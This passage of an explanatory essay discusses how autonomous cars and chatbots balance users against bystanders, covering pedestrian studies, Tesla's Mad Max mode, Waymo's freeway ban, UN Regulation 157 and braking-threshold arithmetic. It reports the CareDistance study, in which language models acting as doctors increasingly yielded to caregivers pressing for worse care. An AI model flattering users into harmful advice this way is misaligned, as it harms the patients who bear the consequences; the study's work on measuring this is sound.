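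Pedestrians may also want more room from a driverless car than from an identical one with a driver. Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (*Autonomy bias*, 2024) showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight videos of pedestrians crossing in front of cars. All the cars presumably had human drivers, but the researchers described a random half of each participant's videos as showing self-driving cars. On average, participants rated the crossings in that half as slightly less comfortable and safe for the pedestrian.

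From these ratings, Gill and colleagues calculated how much extra time a driverless car would have to leave between itself and a pedestrian to make up for the difference. The average person needed 0.4 seconds, but satisfying 85% of people took 3.7 seconds. At 30 km/h, those gaps are about 3 and 31 metres. Passengers would hardly notice the shorter delay but might object to the longer one at every crossing.

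A pedestrian who feels uneasy on every walk is worse off, so a company has reason to take this discomfort seriously even though the videos were the same and the label didn't change the danger. Gill and colleagues suggest that the bias may fade as people become familiar with the cars, in which case a company could start with a longer gap and measure again later. Viewers were judging someone else's crossing on a screen, so people could want a different amount of extra time on a real street.

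### Speeding and honking

Speed can put users and bystanders in conflict more directly. *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) describes a new driving profile for Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. Social media users reported that cars in this mode drove faster and could exceed the speed limit. Tesla reposted a description that recommended the mode to people running late and described it weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace".

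As of October 24, 2025, NHTSA had asked Tesla about Mad Max mode and was still gathering information. It said the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, it had opened a broader investigation into 2.9 million Teslas, citing 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports concerned Full Self-Driving in general, so they don't show how dangerous Mad Max was.

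Suppose, as an invented example, that such a mode drives at 60 km/h where the car would otherwise drive at 50. The user saves 12 seconds per kilometre. If a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead and the car brakes at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h stops about 2 metres short, but one travelling at 60 hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h. Holding the driver responsible for a crash may discourage this choice, and the driver also runs some risk in a crash, but the pedestrian still has no say in the car's speed.

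Bystanders can also object to a car that puts nobody in danger. In August 2024, people living beside a San Francisco parking lot complained that empty Waymo cars were honking at one another in the middle of the night. Waymo explained that its cars honked to prevent low-speed collisions when another vehicle reversed towards them, and that it hadn't expected this to happen so often in its own lots. It then changed the software.

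A limit on risk would not have prevented this problem, because the honking was meant to reduce risk. The problem was easy to fix because no passenger benefited from the honking. A harder case would be a car that honks at night to hurry a delivery van out of its way, which would save the passenger a few minutes but disturb the sleep of everyone on the street.

### When a caregiver asks on a patient's behalf

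Software can affect bystanders too. If a woman asks a chatbot how to care for her elderly father, he bears the consequences of the advice. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces CareDistance, a test built from 450 such cases, divided equally among older adults, children and animals. In each case, medical guidance supported one course of action over another.

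The researchers gave language models the role of a doctor or vet. A simulated caregiver either asked a neutral question or asked for the worse option, then continued the conversation for up to five replies. Another model judged whether the advice was still appropriate. The table shows how often each model's advice had become inappropriate by the fifth reply, counting only cases that the model had answered properly when first asked the neutral question.

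| Model | Neutral conversation | Caregiver wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of the models rarely gave in at once. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, had given inappropriate advice in 7% of cases after one reply and 42% after two. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still listing the medical objections. The judge rated most failures as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

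The true effect may be smaller than the table suggests. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In the part of that sample that allowed a direct comparison, the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 20 percentage points in one trainee's ratings and 17 in the other's, compared with 47 in the automatic judge's. The simulated caregivers also kept asking for the worse option, and the study can't show how often real caregivers would.

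Mishra and colleagues tested whether models' responses depended on who would bear the consequences. They used 112 cases in which an older patient could plausibly have asked for advice directly, and made the same request come from either the patient or the patient's adult child. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the child, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

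A competent patient can choose worse care for themselves, but a son or daughter can't choose it for them in the same way. One would therefore hope that models resist caregivers more than patients, even if the best medical advice is the same for both. When caregivers pressed for the worse option, models asked about the patient's wishes, or suggested checking them, in fewer than one in five of the replies examined.

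Telling the models to put appropriate care for the patient first helped only partly. In the children's cases, the failure rate fell from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore can't rely on this instruction and have to decide how much the caregiver's wishes should count.

### Five ways to decide

In an invented example, a company must choose how fast its cars approach a crossing. Passengers and pedestrians rated four speeds on a scale from 0 to 10, and pedestrians also said which speeds they would accept.

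| Approach speed | Passengers' average rating | Pedestrians' average rating | Pedestrians who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| 30 km/h | 6 | 7 | 95% |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 5 | 80% |
| 50 km/h | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Four common rules lead to four different speeds:

| Rule | How it works | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Add the two ratings, here with equal weights | 50 km/h |
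| Bystander veto | Drop any speed that even one pedestrian rejects, then let passengers choose | 20 km/h |
| Protecting the worst-off | Choose the speed at which the less satisfied group is most satisfied | 30 km/h |
| User choice within a bystander limit | Drop any speed that fewer than 80% of pedestrians accept, then let passengers choose | 40 km/h |

A weighted sum uses all the ratings, but a small change in the weights can change the result. The result is still 50 km/h if pedestrians' ratings count 1.3 times as much as passengers', but it drops to 30 km/h if they count 1.4 times as much. Adding the ratings also treats a point as equal for both groups, although a passenger's point may represent a few seconds of travel time and a pedestrian's a risk of injury.

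A rule that protects the worst-off group requires the same comparison between groups, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. Passengers are the less satisfied group at 30 km/h. If they rated that speed 3 instead of 6, the rule would choose 40 km/h, which they prefer.

A veto avoids comparing the groups and protects a pedestrian whose needs are unusual. But it lets one person slow every car in the city, and it can rule out every option. If a driver behind the car vetoed speeds of 20 km/h or less as too slow, and one pedestrian vetoed everything faster, the car would have no permitted speed.

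Letting users choose within a limit set by bystanders is less fragile, because it takes more than one objector to block a behavior. It also distinguishes what people want for themselves from what they impose on others. German government guidelines, as Mayer and colleagues describe them, apply a similar idea to unavoidable crashes. They prohibit a car from sacrificing people who didn't create the risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who did, such as its passengers.

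The problem with such a limit is that the 20% who reject 40 km/h may be the people most at risk, such as those who walk slowly. A company could address this by requiring 80% acceptance within each vulnerable group as well as overall. It would have to recruit enough people from each group to measure acceptance, because its records don't include people who avoid the crossing.

The fifth method compares people's reasons instead of their ratings. Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, designed it for a robot that gives physical tests to frail older people. If a test goes wrong, the caregiver may want to repeat it while the patient wants to stop. Each option and each reason starts with a strength of 0.5, and reasons can support or attack an option or another reason. If E is the total strength of the supporting reasons minus that of the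 attacking ones, the option's final strength is

0.5 + 0.5 × E² / (1 + E²)

when E is positive. When E is negative, the second term is subtracted instead.

In one example, the caregiver wants to repeat the test for two reasons, because the robot sometimes measures inaccurately and because patients should get a second chance. The patient gives one reason to stop, a lack of time. For repeating the test, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Repeating therefore has a strength of 0.6 and stopping has a strength of 0.4, so the robot repeats the test. The patient then loses balance, which adds the risk of falling as a reason to stop, with a strength of 0.6. E falls to −0.1, which makes stopping slightly stronger than repeating (0.505 to 0.495), and the robot doesn't repeat any further tests.

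The car could use the same arithmetic to choose between 50 and 30 km/h at the crossing. If passengers say they are late and the road is clear, while a pedestrian says only that he walks slowly, 50 km/h wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the car then detects a child near the kerb, and a nearby school strengthens that concern, 30 km/h wins by 0.505 to 0.495.

This method makes it easy to explain a decision and to change it when the situation changes. But the passengers were ahead at first only because they gave two reasons and the pedestrian gave one. A company could give safety reasons more strength, but it would again face the problem of choosing weights. Civit and colleagues warn that giving a caregiver's medical arguments more strength could reduce the patient's autonomy.

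The robot's decision also depends on which arguments the designer lists. Civit and colleagues calculated the result for all 262,144 combinations of 18 arguments in the case where the caregiver wanted to repeat the test and the patient didn't. The robot sided with the patient in 83% of them. Without the arguments about falling, that figure dropped to 50%. For a car, somebody would have to write the pedestrian's arguments in advance, because the pedestrian can't submit any while crossing.

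For the crossing, letting users choose within a bystander limit seems the best default of the five. Arguments could then help people decide where to set the limit and when to change it.

### When one side has an emergency

Suppose a passenger on the way to the crossing develops chest pain and needs a hospital. Passengers' ratings of the four speeds might change to 0, 2, 6 and 10. Protecting the worst-off now leads to 40 km/h instead of 30. The weighted sum still gives 50, but it understates the emergency. The top rating was already 10 when passengers only wanted to save time, so it cannot rise now that a life may be at stake.

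The veto and the bystander limit change only if pedestrians accept more risk for a stranger's emergency. They might, since 88% of people excused the diabetic customer who went to the front of the line. The limit would rise from 40 to 50 km/h if the share who accept 50 rose from 40% to 85%, but not if it rose only to 60%. The company has to ask pedestrians about emergencies separately. It also has to warn the people at the crossing, because a robotaxi carrying a sick passenger looks like any other and, unlike an ambulance, has no siren.

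Slowing down for pedestrians may delay the sick passenger less than it seems. Covering the last 100 metres before a crossing at 30 km/h instead of 50 takes about 5 seconds longer, so ten crossings would add less than a minute. The car might recover that time on a road without pedestrians, or by arranging to meet an ambulance. A remote operator should confirm the emergency before the car uses any higher speed limit. Otherwise, a passenger who was late for work could claim to be ill.

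The car has much less time to respond when the emergency is the pedestrian's. If somebody steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car has to brake at about 4.8 m/s² to stop in time. Braking that hard usually just jolts the passenger, but the pedestrian may die if the car doesn't stop. Under any of the rules, the car should stop, provided the ratings reflect those stakes.

The harder conflict is between two bystanders. A motorcyclist close behind the car is safer if it brakes at 5 m/s² than at 8, and 5 is just enough to save the pedestrian. But if the brakes take half a second to respond, only 13 metres remain and the car must brake at 7.4 m/s². Giving each bystander a veto could rule out every option. The company has to decide beforehand how much risk to the motorcyclist it will accept to be more certain of missing the pedestrian, and the passenger's preference for a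 smooth ride should barely affect that decision.

The same distinction applies to caregivers. Suppose a woman has hurt her back and asks a chatbot whether her father can stay in bed all weekend because she can't lift him. Her problem is real, but the chatbot should help her find someone to lift him instead of approving worse care. Models did badly on such requests. When caregivers who wanted the worse option also stressed practical difficulties, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 34% to 65%. If her father suddenly can't speak clearly, he may be having a stroke, and the chatbot should tell her right away to call an ambulance, even if she wants to wait until morning.

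## Turning the answers into rules of behavior

Once a company knows what passengers, pedestrians and motorcyclists will accept at a crossing, it must write instructions that a car can follow. The table shows what those instructions might contain, based on the invented answers used earlier to illustrate the acceptance function.

| Part of the specification | Example for the crossing |
|---|---|
| Share of passengers to satisfy | 80% |
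| Routine limit on braking | 2.5 m/s² |
| Emergency limit on braking | As hard as necessary to stop in time, up to 8 m/s² |
| Trigger for the emergency limit | A 2% chance that somebody will otherwise be hit |
| When the car is unsure | Slow down gently and keep checking |

The routine limit is the 80% threshold from those answers. The 80% threshold for the emergency was too gentle to stop the car in time, because a quarter of the passengers rejected 8 m/s². Sparing passengers a jolt does not justify hitting someone, so the emergency limit is based on what the brakes can do. The words "as hard as necessary" are meant to protect the driver behind.

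The trigger is more difficult, because a car rarely knows whether an emergency is real.

### How sure the car has to be

Let p be the probability that the car will hit somebody unless it brakes harder than its routine limit. A false alarm, in which the car brakes hard and nobody was in danger, costs F. A miss, in which the car doesn't brake hard and somebody was in danger, costs M, the harm that hard braking would have prevented. The average costs of the two choices are

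brake hard: (1 − p) × F

carry on: p × M

Braking hard has the lower cost when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless jolt to the passenger counts as a harm of 1 and hitting a pedestrian counts as a harm of 1,000. The trigger is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If a motorcyclist is close behind, a hard stop might also have a 1.9% chance of causing a crash as bad as hitting the pedestrian. That adds 19 to the expected harm of a false alarm, so F is 20 and the trigger rises to about 2%.

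The difference matters when the chance of an emergency is, say, 1%. Carrying on then causes an average harm of 10. Braking hard causes a harm of about 1 if the designer counts only the passenger's jolt, but about 20 if the harm to the motorcyclist is included. So the car would brake only if the designer left out the motorcyclist.

The formula leaves out the danger that hard braking poses to the motorcyclist when the emergency is real. Including it raises the trigger only slightly, from 1.96% to 2.00%.

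Only the ratio of M to F matters, so a company could ask people how many needless hard stops they would accept to prevent one collision with a pedestrian. An answer of 50 implies a trigger of about 2%, and an answer of 1,000 implies about 0.1%. Passengers and motorcyclists would probably give different answers. The car can also adjust the trigger to the traffic behind it, using 0.1% when the road is empty and 2% when someone is following closely.

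### Why cars brake for nothing

A low braking threshold makes needless hard stops inevitable. A car that brakes at a probability of exactly 0.1% will stop needlessly 999 times out of 1,000, even if its estimate is perfect.

Suppose 10 of every million approaches to a crossing are emergencies. The car's software detects all 10 but also raises the alarm on 1,000 harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance of a real emergency is 10 in 1,010, or about 1%. With a trigger of 0.1%, the car brakes hard 1,010 times, 1,000 of those times unnecessarily. With a trigger of 2%, it never brakes hard, and it hits 10 people. If better sensors cut the false alarms from 1,000 to 100, the chance of a real emergency after an alarm rises to about 9%, and the car should brake hard under either trigger.

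Unwarranted hard braking can therefore have several causes. The software may overestimate the danger, as Zoox's did in San Francisco when it wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle. The designer may have set F too low by leaving out the people behind the car. Or the software and the costs may both be right, and a car that catches rare emergencies will also make some needless stops. Passengers can't tell which cause was responsible, so their complaints don't show what to fix.

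The car can often respond more mildly if it acts early. Suppose slowing gently has a penalty of 0.1 and prevents 90% of the harm, because a slower car can stop in a shorter distance if the pedestrian steps out. With F at 20 and M at 1,000, slowing gently is better than carrying on once the chance of an emergency exceeds 0.01%, and hard braking becomes the best choice only above about 17%. The car then responds to much weaker signs of danger but makes far fewer violent stops, which is why the specification tells an unsure car to slow down. Slowing gently is no longer an option once the pedestrian is two seconds away, so it depends on the car's approach speed and on noticing the pedestrian early.

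### The emergency line in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a boundary between routine and emergency braking. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, with a driver available to take over, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

Under the version that took effect in January 2023, a collision risk is imminent if the car can't avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 m/s². The car must then make an emergency maneuver, which may involve steering or braking as hard as possible. Any demand for braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency maneuver. This resembles the earlier definition of an emergency, with an ordinary limit of 5 m/s².

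The regulation also has lower limits for less urgent situations, including limits on how hard the car may make other people brake.

| Situation | Who brakes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lane change | The automated car | 2 m/s² |
| Ordinary lane change | A vehicle approaching in the new lane | 3 m/s² |
| Lane change while stopping after a failure or an unanswered request to take over | A vehicle approaching in the new lane | 3.7 m/s² |
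| Stopping after a failure or an unanswered request to take over | The automated car | 4 m/s², with brief exceptions |
| Swerving out of the lane to avoid a collision | A vehicle in the other lane | Must not have to brake "unmanageably" |

So the more urgent the situation, the greater the burden the car may place on a bystander. The passenger studies could not measure this, and it isn't clear that anyone asked bystanders about it. According to a record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a Korean delegate noted in 2021 that the regulation took its reference braking values from UN Regulation 13-H, an existing rule on car brakes.

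The 5 m/s² line is also well above 3.5 m/s², the hardest braking that Carlowitz's passengers accepted. A stop at 4.5 m/s² falls below the line, so it counts as routine under the regulation, although that study never tested one. The regulation separately requires the car to anticipate trouble and drive smoothly, which should make such stops rare.

A braking figure doesn't tell the car how certain it must be. For a vehicle cutting in at a steady, slower speed, the regulation handles this with a minimum viewing time. The car must avoid the collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than

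v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the earlier formula for required braking, solved for time, with braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the car is closing at 50 km/h, the minimum is 1.5 seconds.

The regulation also deals with startled drivers. The system may delay handing over control during an emergency maneuver until the danger has passed.

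### Separate modes, ranked rules and changing preferences

The simplest way to specify the change from routine to emergency behavior is to give the car separate modes, each with its own limits and conditions for entering and leaving. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed version in which every condition also has a required level of confidence.

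In their example, a car on a highway decides for itself how to balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic. Its driver has agreed to a trip up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that the trip will take longer than that, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

By the trigger formula, a confidence level of 85% makes sense only if a needless question is almost six times as bad as failing to ask about a delay. That may be true for a driver who is reading. The same level would be disastrous where a pedestrian is involved, so a designer can't choose one level for every condition.

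The example also avoids the common problem of a car switching back and forth between modes when it is near the boundary. The car enters highway mode only if it will stay on the highway for at least 60 seconds, but remains in that mode until 30 seconds before the exit. Similarly, a car at a crossing could start emergency braking at a probability of 2% and stop braking only when the probability falls below 0.5%.

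Rakow and colleagues propose that the car pass any decision beyond its authority to a driver or remote operator. The car would estimate the last moment at which an answer could still help and prepare a fallback maneuver in case none came. In an emergency at a crossing, that moment has usually already passed, so the fallback determines what the car does. The paper describes a design and reports no road tests of it.

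A car that follows ranked rules, which engineers call a rulebook, needs no separate emergency mode. The car first finds the behaviors that best satisfy the most important rule, then uses the next rule to choose among those, and so on. Suppose the rules are to avoid hitting people ahead, to avoid a crash from behind and to keep passengers comfortable, in that order. On an empty road, every rate of braking satisfies the first two rules, so the car chooses the most comfortable one. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, braking at 2.5 m/s² breaks the first rule, while 5 and 8 m/s² both satisfy it. Of those two, 5 m/s² better satisfies the second rule, so the car chooses it without considering comfort.

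Strict ranking works badly with probabilities, though. If the first rule is to make the chance of hitting someone as small as possible, the car must accept any amount of discomfort and delay to reduce that chance from one in a billion to one in two billion. It would drive very slowly past every parked van and brake hard for shadows. In the trigger formula, this amounts to making M infinite, which lowers the trigger to zero. Designers can avoid this by treating the first rule as satisfied once the chance is below some risk threshold, but they still have to ask the people at risk what that threshold should be.

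In the third form, the car's preferences change with what it observes. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a self-driving car that must move into the right lane to make way for an emergency vehicle. Crossing a solid line normally breaks the rules and makes other drivers honk. The model uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers while reducing its uncertainty.

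The car's rules mildly favor the right lane in normal conditions, favor it much more strongly in an emergency, and weigh against honking equally in both. The car starts by assigning a 12.5% probability to an emergency. A siren is 87.5% likely to sound in an emergency and 12.5% likely to sound otherwise, so by Bayes' rule, hearing it once raises the probability of an emergency to 50%. A second, independent siren reading would raise it to 87.5%.

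Constant and colleagues tested seven combinations of line and siren. When the line was full, the car stayed in its lane unless there was a siren, in which case it crossed despite the honking. When a full line later became dashed, the car waited for the dashes if there was no siren and crossed early if there was one. The model's confidence in its plan stayed low without a siren and rose once a siren made clear what to do. The researchers suggest that a colored light on the roof could show this confidence to other drivers.

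The simulation shows that one set of preferences can produce both the rule and its exception. It doesn't show that people would accept the result, because the researchers chose the preferences by hand to illustrate the idea. They describe the model as built for one task and unable to learn from experience, although a version could learn its settings from observed behavior. The trigger is still there, but it is implicit in how negatively the model scores honking compared with blocking an ambulance, which makes it harder for a regulator to find.

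For the crossing, ranked rules with stated tolerances seem the best choice, because pedestrians and regulators can read the order and dispute the numbers. Modes are still useful for contexts that change slowly and that a map can supply, such as a school zone during school hours. A company could also let passengers choose a driving style, ranked below the other rules and kept within limits bystanders accept.

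### When a chatbot user's life is at risk

Published rules for language models make a similar exception. Suppose a company builds a recipe assistant on a language model and tells it to discuss only cooking. A user writes that a guest ate nuts and now has a swelling throat.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its model Claude would normally follow a business's restriction on topics, since the business may have good reasons to limit its product. But when life is at risk, Claude should by default direct the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the business's instructions. This rule ranks the user's survival above the business's choice of topics.

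The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec included a similar instruction. If the user or another person is in imminent danger, the model should try to prevent the harm when relevant to the conversation, give any immediate guidance needed, and urge the user to get help from local authorities or professionals. It should do so without lecturing or making unfounded accusations.

Both exceptions mainly change what the model tells people. They don't give a software agent general permission to override its user. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should prefer cautious steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over drastic action. The trigger formula also supports treating advice and action differently. A needless sentence about calling an ambulance takes the user only a moment to read, so a small chance of danger justifies including it. Sending an ambulance to a false alarm could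 delay help for someone else, so it requires much stronger evidence.

Neither document gives a probability above which the exception applies, so the model has to judge whether a swollen throat is an emergency. This makes the rule flexible but hard to check.

### Waymo's freeway ban

A specification fails if the car applies the right rule in the wrong context. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

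On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, and said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Overtaking slow vehicles is normal on a freeway, but not when they are patrol cars controlling the traffic. These situations don't fit a simple division between routine and emergency. Nobody was about to be hit, so a trigger based on imminent collision wouldn't have fired, but the usual permission to use the lane or overtake no longer applied. UN Regulation 157 lists road construction and approaching emergency or enforcement vehicles as examples of "unplanned events", in which the system must ask the driver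 to take over. A robotaxi has no driver to ask, so it needs its own rule for when normal traffic rules are suspended, such as stopping short of the closure and contacting remote staff.

Neither Potter nor Sataua reports why the software went wrong. It may have failed to recognize the closure and the patrol cars, which would call for better detection, or recognized them and responded badly, which would call for a better rule. Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably both detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

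Good average safety did not prevent the ban. Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. By this measure, they are between five and six times as safe, which is more than Liu's respondents demanded for injuries in either country. But an average over all roads can be good even if the cars perform poorly in a rare context. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, also says that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so much of that record may not describe the cars now on the road.

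The failures had also happened before. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, and its June recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the DMV found that the incursions continued. When the same kind of failure recurs after a fix, there is a strong reason to reexamine how the car recognizes the context instead of correcting one more case.

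### Reopening a threshold after release

Regulators are starting to rely more on evidence from cars in use. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The drafts relied more on companies' safety management, documented safety arguments and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs record of a March meeting. The draft described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* would require manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences. A company still has to decide which reports mean that a threshold is wrong.

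If someone is injured even though the car followed its specification, the threshold should be reviewed at once, because the specification allowed the harm. If the car broke the specification, the software needs fixing first.

Judging complaints about comfort takes a larger sample, because a few people will dislike any limit. Suppose the company aims to satisfy 80% of passengers and surveys 400 randomly chosen riders each month, including some who have stopped using the service. It should expect about 80 of them to object. Chance alone would rarely produce more than 96 objections, so if there are more, the company has reason to measure the threshold again.

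The bar should be lower for bystanders, who have fewer ways to complain. Rakow and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who feels intimidated by a passing car. If the car recorded only its speed and distance, the cause may remain unclear. Recording the lighting, the road surface and splashing water might show that the usual gap is acceptable on a dry day but not in the rain. The complaint would then add rain to the context the rule considers, as well as changing the required gap.

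A single override may reflect one nervous driver. When several safety drivers brake at the same junction, the company should replay the recordings in simulation to see what the car would have done. If the car would have stopped in time but later than people could tolerate, the company should review the comfort threshold or the approach speed. A failure to stop in time would be a more urgent problem.

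The company should also test the probabilities behind the trigger. Suppose its cars braked hard 1,000 times when the software put the chance of a pedestrian stepping out at 5%. If that estimate was right, about 50 pedestrians should have stepped out. If only five did, the software is overestimating the danger, and asking people again how many false alarms they will accept won't fix that. The check is imperfect because a pedestrian who sees the car stop may decide to cross.

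Habituation can move a threshold without anyone deciding to move it. Suppose regular riders get used to the braking, and at each review 80% of them accept another 0.1 m/s². After ten reviews, the routine limit has risen from 2.5 to 3.5 m/s², although no single change was noticeable. A car stopping from 50 km/h now needs 28 metres instead of 39, which leaves 11 metres less for the driver behind, who hasn't been riding in the car and may not be used to the harder braking.

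A company can detect this drift by giving first-time riders the same test each year and comparing their answers with those of regular riders. If only the regular riders have changed, the company could offer them firmer braking as an option when nobody is following closely, and keep the original limit for everyone else. The company should ask the people outside the car again before raising the general limit.

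People can also get used to warnings. If a chatbot mentions emergency services in every conversation about a headache, its users may stop reading the message before they need it. Each false alarm then annoys people and makes the next real warning less likely to work, so the threshold for giving a warning should be higher than annoyance alone would justify.
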